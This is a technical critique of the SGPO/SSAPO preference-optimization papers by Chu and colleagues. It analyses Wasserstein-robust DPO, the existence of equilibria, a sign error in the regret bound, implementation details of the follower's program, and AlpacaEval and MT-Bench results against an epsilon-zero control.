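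If the window is the range of margins already in the data, the follower can't lower the pairs at 0.5 any further. Its best move is to shift 6.7% of the mass from margin 2 to margin 0.5, which raises the average loss by only 0.023. This reweights the data so that the low-margin pairs count for 56.7% of the total instead of 50%. If the window instead has a fixed floor, the floor gets further away as training raises the margins. The follower's move then becomes more like the unrestricted one, which has no effect on the policy.

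### Why compute the follower at all

Chu and colleagues keep a numerical follower, although the lemma would let a developer skip it and run DPO. Their training algorithm uses the worst-case distribution to reweight labels the model produced itself, so that noisy or biased labels do not disrupt training. The lemma cannot supply those weights because it gives only the worst-case value, not the distribution. A numerical follower can also stay within a bounded window, where the lemma's formula no longer holds.

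On an unbounded line, though, the solver's problem has no exact solution, because the follower can always gain by moving less mass further. The distribution the solver returns therefore depends on settings such as bounds on the variables or the stopping tolerance. These settings determine how training differs from DPO, so a developer should choose them as carefully as the radius.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn showed that the search over all distributions in a Wasserstein ball reduces to a finite convex program if the loss is the maximum of finitely many concave functions. The logistic loss is convex, but the maximum of several tangent lines approximates it from below, and each line is concave. On a window from −3 to 3, thirteen tangents spaced 0.5 apart keep the error below 0.008. The program has one variable for the multiplier on the radius constraint and one for each pair's worst-case loss,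 plus auxiliary variables whose number grows with the number of pairs times the number of tangents. For margins in a window, sorting gives the exact answer without tangents or a solver, so the program is more useful when data points have several dimensions and sorting no longer works.

The follower's answer, a worst-case distribution, is also small enough to store. *On Linear Optimization over Wasserstein Balls* (Yue, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2020) proves that with N data points, some worst-case distribution has at most N + 1 points, under conditions that guarantee that one exists. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) traces this bound from N + 3 in 2012 through N + 2 to N + 1. It also notes that N points are enough if the loss is concave and the space is bounded, but can be too few for other losses.

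The two-pair example shows why. The follower's best answer spreads the mass over three margins, with 50% at 2, 43.3% at 0.5 and 6.7% at −1. If each kind of pair had to move as a whole, the best move would be to lower the 0.5 margin to 0.3, which raises the average loss by 0.040 instead of 0.056. An algorithm that gives every pair a single altered margin therefore underestimates how much the adversary can raise the loss, though a single split matters little when there are thousands of pairs.

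### Whether an equilibrium exists

The existence proof relies on the Wasserstein ball being compact. In a compact set, every sequence has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set, and a continuous function on such a set attains its minimum. The follower would then always have a best response.

On the real line, however, a W1 ball is not compact in the W1 distance. In the two-pair example, the follower can lower 1% of the total mass by 10 from a margin of 0.5, or 0.1% by 100, or 0.01% by 1,000, and so on. Each resulting distribution uses the whole budget, so it is exactly 0.1 from the original. But any two of them are at least 0.18 apart, so no subsequence converges.

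Yue and colleagues prove that Wasserstein balls are compact under weak convergence, including on the real line. A vanishing share of mass does not affect weak convergence, however far away it is, so the sequence above converges weakly to the original margins. But the average loss is not continuous under weak convergence, since it approaches 0.4005 along the sequence and equals 0.3005 at the limit. The proof needs the ball to be compact and the loss to be continuous under the same kind of convergence, and on an unbounded line neither this kind nor the stronger one provides both.

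No other proof can fill this gap, because the theorem is false on the unbounded line. An equilibrium requires a best response P*, but the logistic loss has no worst-case distribution at any positive radius, as shown in the previous section. The game therefore has no Stackelberg equilibrium for any policy class.

Yue and colleagues also give an easily checked condition under which a worst-case distribution exists. The loss must grow no faster than the distance raised to some power smaller than the order of the ball. The logistic loss grows linearly with distance, so it just fails the condition for a W1 ball and meets it for a ball of order 2. On a bounded space, a worst-case distribution exists without this condition because the two senses of convergence agree.

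Much of the theorem therefore holds with small changes. If margins must stay in a fixed bounded window, the follower always has a best response. If the set of policies is also compact and the margins change continuously with the policy's parameters, the leader has an optimal policy and an equilibrium exists. Without a window, the leader still has an optimal policy under the same assumptions, since this is the claim that DPO has one. The follower can then get arbitrarily close to its best value but cannot reach it.

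Requiring the policy set to be compact is a real restriction, because DPO has no optimal policy if the model can fit every label and its parameters are unbounded.

The February version did not have this problem in principle. With a maximum length, there are finitely many responses and therefore finitely many pairs. Distributions over a finite set form a compact set, and the average loss is continuous on it, so a worst-case distribution always exists. Defining the ball over margins instead removed the need for a distance between texts, but margins lie on an unbounded line, where the proof fails.

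### Whether the alternation converges

The convergence proof needs the follower's best response to change only a little when the policy changes a little. This does not follow from the values changing only a little, as the proof assumes. For example, lowering 1% of the mass by 10 raises the average loss by 0.090, and lowering 0.1% by 100 raises it by 0.099. These values differ by only 0.009, but the two distributions are 0.18 apart, close to the largest distance possible in a ball of radius 0.1.

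With a fixed bounded window, the conclusion holds for a different reason. The worst-case distribution of margins is unique, because the logistic loss is strictly convex and the follower always moves the lowest margins to the floor first. This ordering also means that the worst-case distribution never moves further than the margins themselves. For example, suppose the policy raises the margin of 0.5 to 0.6, which moves the margins by 0.05 on average. The share of mass at the floor falls from 6.7% to 6.25%, and the W1 distance between the old and new worst cases is exactly 0.05.

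This stability applies to the distribution of margins, not to individual pairs. If two pairs have margins of 0.50 and 0.51, a tiny update can reverse their order, and the follower may then move the second pair instead of the first. The distribution barely changes, but an algorithm that turns the follower's answer into weights on pairs may change those two pairs' weights considerably from one step to the next. The problem is more serious for a ball over responses, where a small change in the policy can make the follower switch between two distant rewrites with almost equal losses.

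A stable follower is not enough to make the alternation converge to an equilibrium. The leader's step holds P_t fixed, but if P_t is a distribution of margins, E_{P_t}[log σ(ξ)] does not contain the policy, so the leader has nothing to optimise. The step needs a rule that links each of the follower's margins to a preference pair, so that the margin can change with the policy.

Different rules give different policies. In the single-feature example with ε = 0.1 and a floor at −3, the equilibrium margin is 1.01. If the mass that the follower has moved stays at −3 during the leader's step while the rest follows the policy, the alternation settles at 1.30 instead. This happens because the follower moves mass only from pairs that contradict the majority, so the leader gives those pairs less weight. The resulting margin is above DPO's 1.05, so the adversary has made the policy more confident when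 it should have reduced its confidence.

If the follower instead applies a fixed downward shift that stays attached to the pair, the shifted mass still responds to the policy, and the alternation settles at 0.99. This is close to the equilibrium but not equal to it, because the leader ignores how its own move changes the distance to the floor. The proximal term changes neither result, since it is zero once the policy stops moving.

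A sound scheme applies the proximal step to the worst-case value, recomputed for each candidate policy. If each step finds the exact maximum, the value never falls, because the old policy is always a candidate. The value cannot exceed zero, so it converges, and the steps shrink towards zero. This argument does not require a convex loss or a stable follower. However, it does not show that the limit is the best policy, and no training step finds an exact maximum for a neural network. On the unbounded line, the scheme is proximal DPO, with the same guarantees and the same result for every ε.

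## What the regret guarantees show

Chu and colleagues claim that the SGPO policy has a regret of at most 2ε on every distribution within the radius ε, and that DPO has a regret of at least δ − 2ε on a distribution at distance δ from the training data. Dividing the DPO bound by the SGPO bound gives an advantage ratio of (δ − 2ε)/(2ε), which is 4 for ε = 0.1 and δ = 1.

Over unrestricted margins, SGPO and DPO have the same optimal policies, so neither can have lower regret and the ratio must be wrong in that case. The proofs show where the error is, and they also matter for versions of the game in which the two methods differ.

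### Regret over margins is always zero

Performance in SGPO is J(π, P) = E_P[log σ(ξ)], the negative of the average logistic loss, and the regret of π on P is

max over π′ of J(π′, P) − J(π, P).

In the later version of the paper, P is a distribution over margins, which are plain numbers, so once P is fixed, E_P[log σ(ξ)] does not depend on the policy. If half the margins are 2 and half are 0.5, J is −0.30 for both a well-trained model and an untrained one. The two terms of the regret are therefore equal, and every policy has zero regret on every distribution.

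With this definition, the 2ε bound is true but uninformative. The claim about DPO is false whenever δ exceeds 2ε, because it implies that a positive number is less than zero.

The February 2025 version avoids this problem, because its distributions are over preference pairs. A pair z = (x, y_w, y_l) has a margin ξ_π(z) that depends on the policy, and performance becomes

J(π, P) = E_P[log σ(ξ_π(z))].

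Two policies can now differ on the same P, but the bound includes a new constant L, the largest change in log σ(ξ_π(z)) per unit of distance between pairs, over all policies in the class. The logistic loss has a slope of at most 1 in the margin, but L can still be large because the margin may change sharply with the pair. J(π, P) and J(π, Q) differ by at most L · W1(P, Q), where W1(P, Q) is the average distance the mass of P has to move to become Q.

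For log-linear policies, L is β times the largest permitted ‖θ − θ_ref‖. L can be large for a ball over texts. For example, if distance counts replaced words, β is 0.1, and replacing one word can change a response's log-probability by 30, L may be as high as 3.

### The upper bound holds for DPO too

With L included, the bound for SGPO becomes 2Lε, and the proof is short. Let V(π) be the lowest performance of π anywhere in the ball, and let π_S be the policy that maximises V. Take any distribution Q in the ball, and let π_Q be the best policy for Q. Then

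J(π_S, Q) ≥ V(π_S) ≥ V(π_Q) ≥ J(π_Q, Q) − 2Lε.

The leftmost inequality holds because Q is in the ball, and V is the minimum over the ball. The middle one holds because π_S maximises V. The last one holds because every distribution in the ball is within ε of the training data, so any two are at most 2ε apart, and the performance of π_Q varies by at most 2Lε across the ball.

Now let π_D be the DPO policy, which has the best performance on the training distribution P̂. Then

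J(π_D, Q) ≥ J(π_D, P̂) − Lε ≥ J(π_Q, P̂) − Lε ≥ J(π_Q, Q) − 2Lε.

This proof uses the same two facts, the optimality of the trained policy and the limit on how fast performance can change, and reaches the same bound. Plain DPO also has the 2Lε guarantee, so the guarantee cannot be a reason to prefer SGPO.

If Q is at distance d < ε from the training data, a more precise calculation slightly favours DPO. The bound for DPO is 2Ld, because its proof only has to cover the distance d in each direction. The bound for SGPO is L(ε + d), because V covers the whole ball, however far the data moved. At d = 0, DPO has no regret by definition, while SGPO may have a regret of up to Lε.

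When Q is outside the ball, the two bounds are the same. A mixture of P̂ and Q with a share ε/d of Q is on the edge of the ball, at distance d − ε from Q. Between that mixture and Q, the performance of π_S falls by at most L(d − ε). The worst performance of π_Q in the ball is at most L(d + ε) below its performance on Q. These two terms add up to 2Ld, which is also the bound for DPO.

The bound is also often too loose to be useful. The reference policy has a loss of 0.69 on any distribution, so its regret never exceeds 0.69. With L = 3 and ε = 0.1, the bound on the trained policy's regret is 0.6, barely better than the 0.69 a developer could guarantee without training.

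### DPO's regret need not grow with the distance

The claim that DPO's regret is at least δ − 2ε looks odd even apart from its proof. DPO does not use the radius ε, so ε can be arbitrarily small, and the claim would then mean that every data shift of size δ gives DPO a regret of at least δ.

Some shifts do not hurt the DPO policy at all. In the earlier single-feature example, φ is +1 for 74% of the pairs and −1 for the rest, and DPO's best w, the margin at φ = +1, is 1.05. Suppose that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and that, after deployment, the same people compare responses that differ twice as much, so φ is +2 or −2. They choose the favoured response σ(2 × 1.05) = 89% of the time. The w that reproduces this percentage is again 1.05, so the DPO policy remains optimal and its regret is zero.

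The data have nevertheless moved a long way. Turning the old distribution into the new one with the least movement means moving 74% of the mass from +1 to +2, 11% from −1 to −2, and 15% from −1 to +2. The average distance is 0.74 + 0.11 + 0.45 = 1.30. For ε = 0.1, the theorem implies that DPO's regret is at least 1.10.

The mistake is in a single step of the proof. For a distribution Q at distance δ, with L = 1 as in the paper, the limit on how fast performance changes gives

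J(π_Q, Q) ≥ J(π_Q, P̂) − δ and J(π_D, Q) ≤ J(π_D, P̂) + δ.

Subtracting one from the other gives

regret of π_D on Q ≥ J(π_Q, P̂) − J(π_D, P̂) − 2δ.

The difference on the right is zero or negative because DPO is the best policy on P̂. The whole right-hand side is therefore negative, so the inequality is weaker than the trivial fact that regret is never negative. The proof by Chu and colleagues changes the −2δ to +δ, and the stated theorem follows from the changed sign. Correcting the algebra would not prove the theorem, because a Lipschitz condition only limits how much performance changes when the data change, and it holds even if performance doesn't change at all.

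A later version of the paper adds a stability assumption. Stability usually means that a small change in the data produces only a small change in the outcome. This helps with an upper bound on regret, but a lower bound needs a guarantee that the change in outcome is large. The shift from φ = ±1 to φ = ±2 is completely stable, because the best policy does not change.

The effect of small shifts on DPO's regret is easier to see when the labels change. Lowering the share of pairs with φ = +1 from 74% to 69% reverses 5% of the labels. Each reversed label moves a distance of 2, so δ is 0.1, and DPO's regret on the new data is 0.006. Lowering the share to 64% doubles δ to 0.2 and raises the regret to 0.024, about four times as much. Regret here grows with the square of δ because the loss is flat near its minimum, so a slightly wrong w increases it very little.

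This pattern is general. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (Fiechtner and Blanchet, 2025) studies the policy that minimises the worst-case regret over a Wasserstein ball. If ordinary training has a unique solution and the loss is smooth enough, the worst-case regret has no term linear in the radius, and the difference between the regret-minimising policy and the ordinary one shrinks faster than the radius. For strictly convex quadratic losses and balls of order 2 or higher, the ordinary solution minimises the worst-case regret at every radius. DPO's logistic loss is not quadratic, but it is smooth, and a log-linear policy with noisy labels normally has a unique best parameter. A lower bound on DPO's regret that is linear in the radius would therefore conflict with this pattern even if the proof had no sign error.

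### The ratio compares different places

The advantage ratio relies on the false lower bound, and it would be meaningless even if that bound were true. Its numerator, δ − 2ε, is positive only when δ is more than twice the radius ε, but its denominator, 2ε, is a bound for distributions no further away than ε, so no distribution meets both conditions. At δ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the ratio gives SGPO a fourfold advantage, but SGPO's actual guarantee is 2Lδ = 2L, the same as DPO's.

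The ratio also improves as the adversary gets weaker. At δ = 1, it is 4 for a radius of 0.1 and 49 for 0.01, and it goes to infinity as the radius goes to zero, where SGPO is identical to DPO.

The abstract in the NeurIPS 2025 proceedings still includes the claim that regret is of order ε within an ε-Wasserstein ball, but it no longer contrasts this with DPO, as an earlier abstract did. The proceedings page shows no correction. The remaining claim is true if L is finite and performance refers to pairs, but it is then equally true of DPO.

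### What the numerical follower adds

An approximation theorem also bounds the error from computing the follower's response instead of assuming it is given. This error comes from replacing the logistic curve with straight segments, grouping preference pairs into batches, and stopping the solver at a set tolerance.

The piecewise-linear approximation is the least concerning source of error. With tangents spaced h apart, the gap between them and the curve is at most h²/32, so halving the spacing cuts this bound to a quarter. The solver's tolerance, which a developer can set, adds directly to the error in the worst-case value.

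Grouping, by contrast, introduces an error because the follower can no longer use one group's budget on another group's pairs. In the earlier example, with margins of 2 and 0.5, a floor at −1 and ε = 0.1, a follower that acts on all the pairs together raises the average loss by 0.056 by using its whole budget on the pairs at 0.5. If the pairs at 2 and the pairs at 0.5 are in separate groups, each with its own budget of 0.1, the average increase is only 0.048. The error is small when groups are large and random, because they resemble the full dataset, but not when they are sorted or very small.

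If the computed worst-case value is off by at most e for every policy, the policy that maximises the computed value has a true worst-case value within 2e of the best, and the regret bound becomes 2Lε + 2e. The theorem is useful for checking that an implementation approximately solves the intended game, but it cannot establish a difference from DPO if the exact game has none.

### The guarantee that min-max training does give

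Min-max training finds the policy in its class with the lowest worst-case loss over the distributions in the ball. If the true distribution is in the ball, this policy's loss is at most the optimal value of the robust problem. This bound on loss is strictly lower than the DPO policy's worst-case loss unless the DPO policy also solves the robust problem.

An adversary that moves features is such a case. In the single-feature example with ε = 0.1, the robust policy has w = 0.58 and DPO has w = 1.05. The worst-case loss, which is the average loss plus εw, is 0.653 for the robust policy and 0.678 for DPO.

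The ranking of the two policies reverses when they are compared by regret. The robust policy is cautious, so its regret is higher when the data turn out to be clearer than the training set suggested. If the share of pairs with φ = +1 rises from 74% to 79%, which uses the whole budget of 0.1, its regret is 0.053 and DPO's is 0.007. If the share falls to 69%, the two are nearly equal, at 0.0055 and 0.0063. Over the entire ball, including distributions with other feature values, the largest regret is about 0.09 for the robust policy and 0.03 for DPO. Both are far below the bound 2Lε, which is 0.4 if the class allows w up to 2.

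Fiechtner and Blanchet show the same trade-off in a standard problem from operations research, where a newsvendor must order papers before knowing demand. A paper costs 0.1 and sells for 2, so running out is much more expensive than having leftovers. Demand in the reference model has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. With 1,000 sampled days, ordinary training gives an order of 116.60 papers, and DRO with an order-2 ball of radius 10 gives 111.54. They compared the two orders on all the normal distributions in the ball. The ordinary order earned more on a large part of them, and its advantage there was larger than its shortfall elsewhere.

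They also distinguish two kinds of regret. Ex-ante regret, the kind used so far, compares a policy with the best single policy for the whole distribution. Ex-post regret compares it with the best choice for each data point. In preference training, a policy tailored to one pair can give that pair an arbitrarily large margin and a loss of practically zero, so ex-post regret is just the loss. DRO can thus be said to minimise ex-post regret, but the benchmark is then a policy chosen with every label known in advance, including the wrong ones.

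### What a real separation looks like

To show that a robust method has less regret than DPO, a theorem would need an upper bound on the robust method's regret over some set of distributions, and a distribution in that set on which DPO's regret exceeds the bound. Comparing upper bounds for the two methods is not enough, because the method with the higher bound may still have less regret.

Nietert and Kuhn (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, carry this out for least squares. The learner predicts m numbers from p features with a linear map. It sees data from one distribution but is evaluated on another, which an adversary picks within an order-2 Wasserstein distance of ε from the first. They measure the difficulty of a problem by κ, which grows with the size of the true coefficients and with the noise in the outputs relative to the weakest feature. No method can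 guarantee a regret below the order of κε², and two methods achieve this order. One minimises the worst-case regret directly. The other runs ordinary least squares with a penalty of ε² times the squared operator norm of the coefficient matrix. The operator norm is the most by which the matrix can stretch any input.

Ordinary least squares has no finite guarantee over the same class of problems. An adversary with enough budget can shrink a weak feature almost to nothing in the observed data, making the fitted coefficients grow without bound. DRO has a finite but suboptimal guarantee. Its worst-case regret is of order (√min(p, m) · κ + √(mκ)) ε². With 100 features, 100 outputs and κ = 4, this is 15 times the optimal rate, up to constant factors. Nietert and Kuhn prove matching lower bounds with explicit constructions, which shows that the gap in worst-case regret is not an artifact of loose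 upper bounds.

Their results also show that ordinary least squares and DRO both reach the optimal rate, up to constants, when ε² is at most one sixteenth of the variance of the weakest feature. DRO also reaches it at any radius if the number of outputs is bounded. None of these rates transfers to DPO, because DPO trains a language model on preference pairs with a logistic loss and a policy that isn't linear. But if robust training does beat DPO in regret, one would expect it to do so when shifts are large and the data is badly conditioned, and the SGPO theorems describe no such case.

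Agarwal and Zhang showed in 2022 that DRO can incur more regret when some distributions are inherently noisier than others, as Nietert and Kuhn recount. This problem is likely to arise with preference data. A group of annotators whose choices are close to coin flips has a high loss under every policy, so a DRO adversary will put its weight on that group.

A method can minimise regret directly, but the computation is harder. Fiechtner and Blanchet prove that when the loss is the maximum of several linear functions, even evaluating the worst-case regret of one fixed policy is NP-hard, although the worst-case loss is tractable. Special structure can make the regret computation tractable, as it does for least squares.

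It does so too in reinforcement learning from human feedback, if the uncertainty is about the reward model and the policy can choose a separate distribution for every prompt. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, solve this case exactly. For each prompt, the adversary may change the learned rewards of the possible responses by a total of δ. The worst-case regret of a policy π is then

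δ + max over i of (r_i − δπ_i) − Σ_i π_i r_i,

where r_i is the learned reward of response i and π_i its probability. The adversary spends its whole budget on raising one response, the one with the best combination of a high learned reward and a low probability under the policy.

Suppose a prompt has two responses, A and B, with learned rewards of 1 and 0, and δ = 2. Ordinary training without a KL penalty produces a policy that always gives A. DRO, which maximises the worst-case reward, splits the probability evenly because the adversary will lower the reward of whichever response the policy favours. The regret-minimising policy gives A 75% of the time.

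| Policy | Probability of A | Worst-case expected reward | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | −1 | 1 |
| DRO | 50% | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Regret minimisation | 75% | −0.75 | 0.75 |

DRO has the best worst-case reward by construction, but its worst-case regret is higher than that of ordinary training because it ignores that A scored higher than B. If A's true reward is 3, the even split gets a reward of 1.5 when 3 was available.

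Wang and colleagues turned the exact solution into a training algorithm. A language model has too many possible responses to list, so the algorithm samples a group and adds a bonus to the learned reward of the responses the adversary would probably raise. The rest is GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that scores each sampled response relative to the others in its group. The budget δ grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy, where the reward model is less reliable.

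In their experiment, a held-out "gold" reward model stood in for true human preference. The peak gold reward was 1.43 for regret minimisation, 1.27 for plain GRPO, 1.20 for PPO (an older reinforcement learning method), and 0.79 for DRO. The gold standard is a model, and these methods train on freshly sampled responses rather than a fixed set of pairs, so the figures are not evidence about DPO. But they are consistent with the two-response example on the point that matters for SGPO's theory, which is that protecting against the worst case in value can leave a policy further from the best available one than no protection at all.

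## Solving the game with self-annotated data

SGPO and DPO train the same policy when margins can be any real number, so any practical advantage of the game must come from how an algorithm computes the follower's answer and uses it in training. Chu and colleagues built such an algorithm, Stackelberg Self-Annotated Preference Optimization (SSAPO). They tested it on a model that labels 97% of its own training pairs, a setting where wrong labels are hard to avoid.

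### The training loop

The loop closely resembles the one in *Spread Preference Annotation* (2024), whose method, SPA, is the main baseline. SPA runs DPO on a small seed of labelled pairs. It then alternates between two steps: the model generates and labels new preference pairs, and a noise-aware form of preference learning trains on them. SSAPO has an adversary in place of SPA's noise handling:

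1. Run DPO on 2,000 labelled seed pairs.
2. Take a batch of new prompts, let the current policy write responses, and let it rank them into winners and losers.
3. Compute the margin of each new pair under the current policy.
4. Solve the follower's problem for these margins, which gives a worst-case distribution.
5. Update the policy with a DPO loss in which each pair has a weight taken from the follower's answer, then return to step 2.

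Chu and colleagues used about 60,000 samples from UltraFeedback. They kept the labels of 2,000 pairs (3.3%) as the seed and split the remaining 58,000 samples into three rounds of 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000. They describe the seed labels as human, but GPT-4 wrote the ratings in UltraFeedback, which matters because a GPT-4 model is also the judge in the evaluation. Their main starting model is Mistral-7B after supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, a set of example conversations. As a second check, they used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained on preferences before release.

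The ranking step affects what information the margins give the follower. SPA ranks two responses by the policy's implicit reward. If SSAPO does the same, every new pair starts with a margin of zero or more, because the response with the higher implicit reward becomes the winner. A wrong self-label reflects the policy's own mistake, so it never starts with the negative margin that an annotator's wrong label often produces by contradicting the policy.

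The pairs with the lowest margins are then those where the policy was least sure of its choice, so their labels are probably wrong most often. A follower that lowers the lowest margins first, as the exact follower does when margins have a floor, concentrates on these least reliable labels, whereas SPA softens them.

### The follower's program

SSAPO computes the worst-case distribution with a finite convex program of the kind Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn derived, in the version that returns the distribution and not only its loss. As before, the highest of several tangent lines stands in for the logistic loss. With K lines ℓ_k(ξ) = a_k ξ + b_k and N pairs with margins ξ_1, …, ξ_N, the program is

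maximise (1/N) Σ_i Σ_k s_ik · ℓ_k(ξ_i − q_ik / s_ik)

subject to

(1/N) Σ_i Σ_k |q_ik| ≤ ε, Σ_k s_ik = 1 for every pair i, and s_ik ≥ 0.

The mixing weight s_ik is the share of pair i's mass that the follower assigns to line k. The variable q_ik is that share multiplied by the distance it moves, so the share ends up at the margin ξ_i − q_ik/s_ik. The constraint on q keeps the average distance within the radius, and the constraint on the sum of the mixing weights keeps each pair's mass fixed.

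If the follower chose the distances directly, the problem would contain products of shares and distances and would not be convex. Using q as the variable instead makes it convex. The problem is also linear because the lines are straight, so each term of the objective equals s_ik(a_k ξ_i + b_k) − a_k q_ik.

The two pairs from before have margins 2 and 0.5, and the radius is 0.1. We approximate the logistic loss with only three lines, tangent to it at −2, 0 and 2, with slopes −0.881, −0.5 and −0.119. The highest line at margin 2 is the flattest, with a value of 0.127, and the highest at margin 0.5 is the middle one, with a value of 0.443. The approximate average loss is 0.285.

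If margins have no floor, the s and q parts of the objective do not interact. The follower does best by assigning each pair to its highest line, which gives the average loss, and spending the whole budget on the steepest line, which adds 0.1 × 0.881 = 0.088. Spending it on either pair gives the same result. This is the earlier formula for the unrestricted game, with the slope of the steepest line in place of 1. The increase again does not depend on the policy.

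As in the exact game, no distribution reaches this value. The program's solution has q = 0.2 and s = 0 on the steepest line for one pair, so the distance q/s is infinite.

With a floor at −1, the program gives the same move as sorting the margins. It assigns 13.3% of the pair at 0.5 to the steepest line and lowers that part to the floor.

### Groups and run times

With K = 6 lines, a single program for all 30,000 pairs in the last round would have 360,000 variables. Chu and colleagues therefore split the pairs at random into groups, usually of 100, and solve one program per group in parallel. Each program has 1,200 variables and its own budget of ε.

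Their solver is sequential least squares programming (SLSQP), a general method for smooth optimization problems that repeatedly solves a simpler quadratic approximation. *Stackelberg Game Preference Optimization* (2025), the February version of the paper, reports CPU run times of 45 minutes for groups of 100, 206 for groups of 200 and 630 for groups of 300. If those runs covered the same number of pairs, each group of 300 took 42 times as long as each group of 100.

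This computation time comes from the choice of solver. A linear programming solver exploits the problem's linear structure and can handle far larger groups. For margins with a floor, the sorting rule needs no solver, and a computer sorts 30,000 numbers in a fraction of a second.

### From the follower's answer to the policy

Algorithm 1 of the paper gives pair i the weight w_i = Σ_k s_ik and minimises the weighted DPO loss. But the program requires this sum to be 1 for every pair, so as printed, all pairs have equal weight whatever the follower does, and the update is ordinary DPO on the self-labelled data.

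In the example with a floor, the pair at 0.5 has 86.7% of its mass on the middle line and 13.3% on the steepest, while the pair at 2 has all its mass on the flattest. Summing each pair's mass gives both a weight of 1, which discards how far the mass moved and which line it ended on, the only information the follower produced. A solver that stops early may return sums slightly different from 1, but those differences are numerical error and aren't systematically related to which pairs are hard.

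Danskin's theorem, the standard result on the gradient of a worst case, shows how the mixing weights should enter. On an unbounded line, the slope of the worst-case loss with respect to ξ_i is (1/N) Σ_k s_ik a_k, where each mixing weight s_ik multiplies the slope a_k of its line before the sum. Since the follower assigns each pair to its highest line, this is the slope of the approximate DPO loss at ξ_i. A correct implementation without a floor would therefore also train by DPO, up to the error of the approximation. With a floor, the gradient has an extra term, which strengthened the pull on the weaker pair by 6% in the earlier two-pair calculation.

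The paper also mentions an optional pull towards the follower's shifted margins. Because the shifts depend on ε, this would let the follower's answer affect training. However, the follower lowers margins, so a literal pull towards its answer would make the policy less confident on the pairs the follower picked. This might help on self-labelled data, in the same way as SPA's softer labels. Evaluating the DPO loss at the lowered margins would instead push those pairs' margins up harder, because the loss is steeper there. The follower's effect therefore depends on an implementation choice that the objective does not specify.

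### Tangents to a different curve

Another difference between the game and its implementation is that the theory puts the Wasserstein ball on margins, while the appendix draws the tangents to −log p for p between 0 and 1. The two are consistent if the follower moves the probability p = σ(ξ) that the policy assigns to the label, rather than the margin ξ. That is a different game, because equal steps in p are not equal steps in ξ.

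For example, reversing a label changes p to 1 − p. For a pair with margin 2, this moves the probability by 0.76 and the margin by 4. If half the pairs have margin 2 and half have margin 0.5, a radius of ε = 0.1 covers random reversals of 20% of the labels when distance is measured in probability, but only 4% when it is measured in margin. The same ε therefore allows a much stronger adversary when distance is measured in probability.

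The loss also behaves differently, because −log p rises to infinity as p approaches 0. An exact follower could therefore make the average loss arbitrarily large at any positive radius by moving a little mass towards p = 0. The tangents prevent this because the leftmost one caps the loss the follower can cause. A tangent drawn at p = 0.1 reaches 3.30 at p = 0, and one drawn at p = 0.05 reaches 4.00, so the position of the leftmost tangent matters as much as the radius. In the margin version, the tangents were a harmless approximation that improved as K grew, but here the approximate game has no finite limit to approach.

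### Results against the baselines

The main benchmark is AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a GPT-4 model compares a policy's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The raw win rate is the share of comparisons the policy wins. The judge tends to prefer longer answers, so the length-controlled win rate uses a regression to estimate what that share would be if the answers were equally long. MT-Bench scores answers to multi-turn questions in areas such as mathematics, coding and writing out of 10.

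| Model and method | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, DPO on the seed only | 9.03 | 7.68 | 6.81 |
| Mistral-7B, iterative DPO, language model as judge | 9.28 | 9.18 | 6.67 |
| Mistral-7B, iterative DPO, PairRM labels | 11.87 | 9.46 | 6.98 |
| Mistral-7B, SPA | 15.39 | 21.13 | 6.94 |
| Mistral-7B, SSAPO | 24.44 | 35.82 | 6.68 |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO on the seed only | 20.61 | 18.04 | – |
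| Llama-3-8B, SPA | 21.85 | 24.95 | 7.86 |
| Llama-3-8B, SSAPO | 33.33 | 40.12 | 8.03 |

PairRM is a small external reward model. Chu and colleagues took most of the baseline results from the SPA paper, so differences in training code and settings may explain part of each gap.

On AlpacaEval, SSAPO beats SPA by 9 and 11 points on the two models after length control. On MT-Bench, it beats SPA only with Llama, scoring 8.03 against 7.86. Mistral with SSAPO scores 6.68, which is below both SPA and DPO trained on the seed data alone, but above the 6.34 the model scored before any preference training. The February version nevertheless describes the MT-Bench scores as corroborating the AlpacaEval gains.

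Mistral-7B with SSAPO also beats Mistral Large, a model with 123 billion parameters, by 24.4% to 21.4% on AlpacaEval. This doesn't show that it is the more capable model, because preference training can teach a small model the kind of answer that a GPT-4 judge likes, and SSAPO's seed labels also come from one. Zephyr-7B-β, which started from the same base model and trained on all the gold labels, has a length-controlled win rate of only 11.75% but an MT-Bench score of 6.87.

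### The run without an adversary

The better control for measuring the adversary's effect is SSAPO with ε = 0, which is self-annotated DPO without a follower. Comparisons with DPO and SPA cannot isolate this effect because SSAPO differs from them in other ways. Chu and colleagues ran the ε = 0 control on Mistral-7B as part of a sweep over the radius.

| Radius ε | 0 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
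| Length-controlled win rate (%) | 19.76 | 24.44 | 22.42 | 23.20 | 19.78 |
| Raw win rate (%) | 26.58 | 35.82 | 32.30 | 32.92 | 25.84 |

The control reaches 19.76%, so self-annotation without an adversary accounts for 10.7 of the 15.4 points between DPO on the seed and the best SSAPO run. The control also beats SPA by 4.4 points, even though SPA guards against wrong labels and the control does not. Unexplained differences between these two training setups therefore matter about as much as the adversary, which appears to add 4.7 points.

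The 4.7-point gain is optimistic, because the headline figure for Mistral-7B, 24.44%, is the best run of this sweep. The sweep used the same benchmark on which the paper then compares SSAPO with other methods, and choosing the best of several noisy results favours lucky runs. Averaged over the four positive radii, the gain is 2.7 points. A win rate near 24% has a standard error of about 1.5 points from the choice of prompts alone, and training adds more randomness.

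Chu and colleagues explain the rise and fall by saying that a moderate radius protects against noise while a large one is too pessimistic. But the radius has no effect in either the exact game over unrestricted margins or the algorithm as printed. If the runs used the printed weights, all five would repeat the same experiment. Either the implementation passes the follower's answer to the policy in some other way, perhaps through the optional pull, or the differences are noise.

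Three runs with different seed data give some idea of the noise. Their length-controlled win rates are 22.43%, 23.20% and 23.75%, a spread much smaller than 4.7 points, which is some evidence for a real effect of ε. All three runs used the adversary, however, and the control has only one run. The raw win rates vary far more, from 24.47% to 32.92%, and follow the average length of the answers:

- 24.47% at 2,121 characters
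- 29.10% at 2,648 characters
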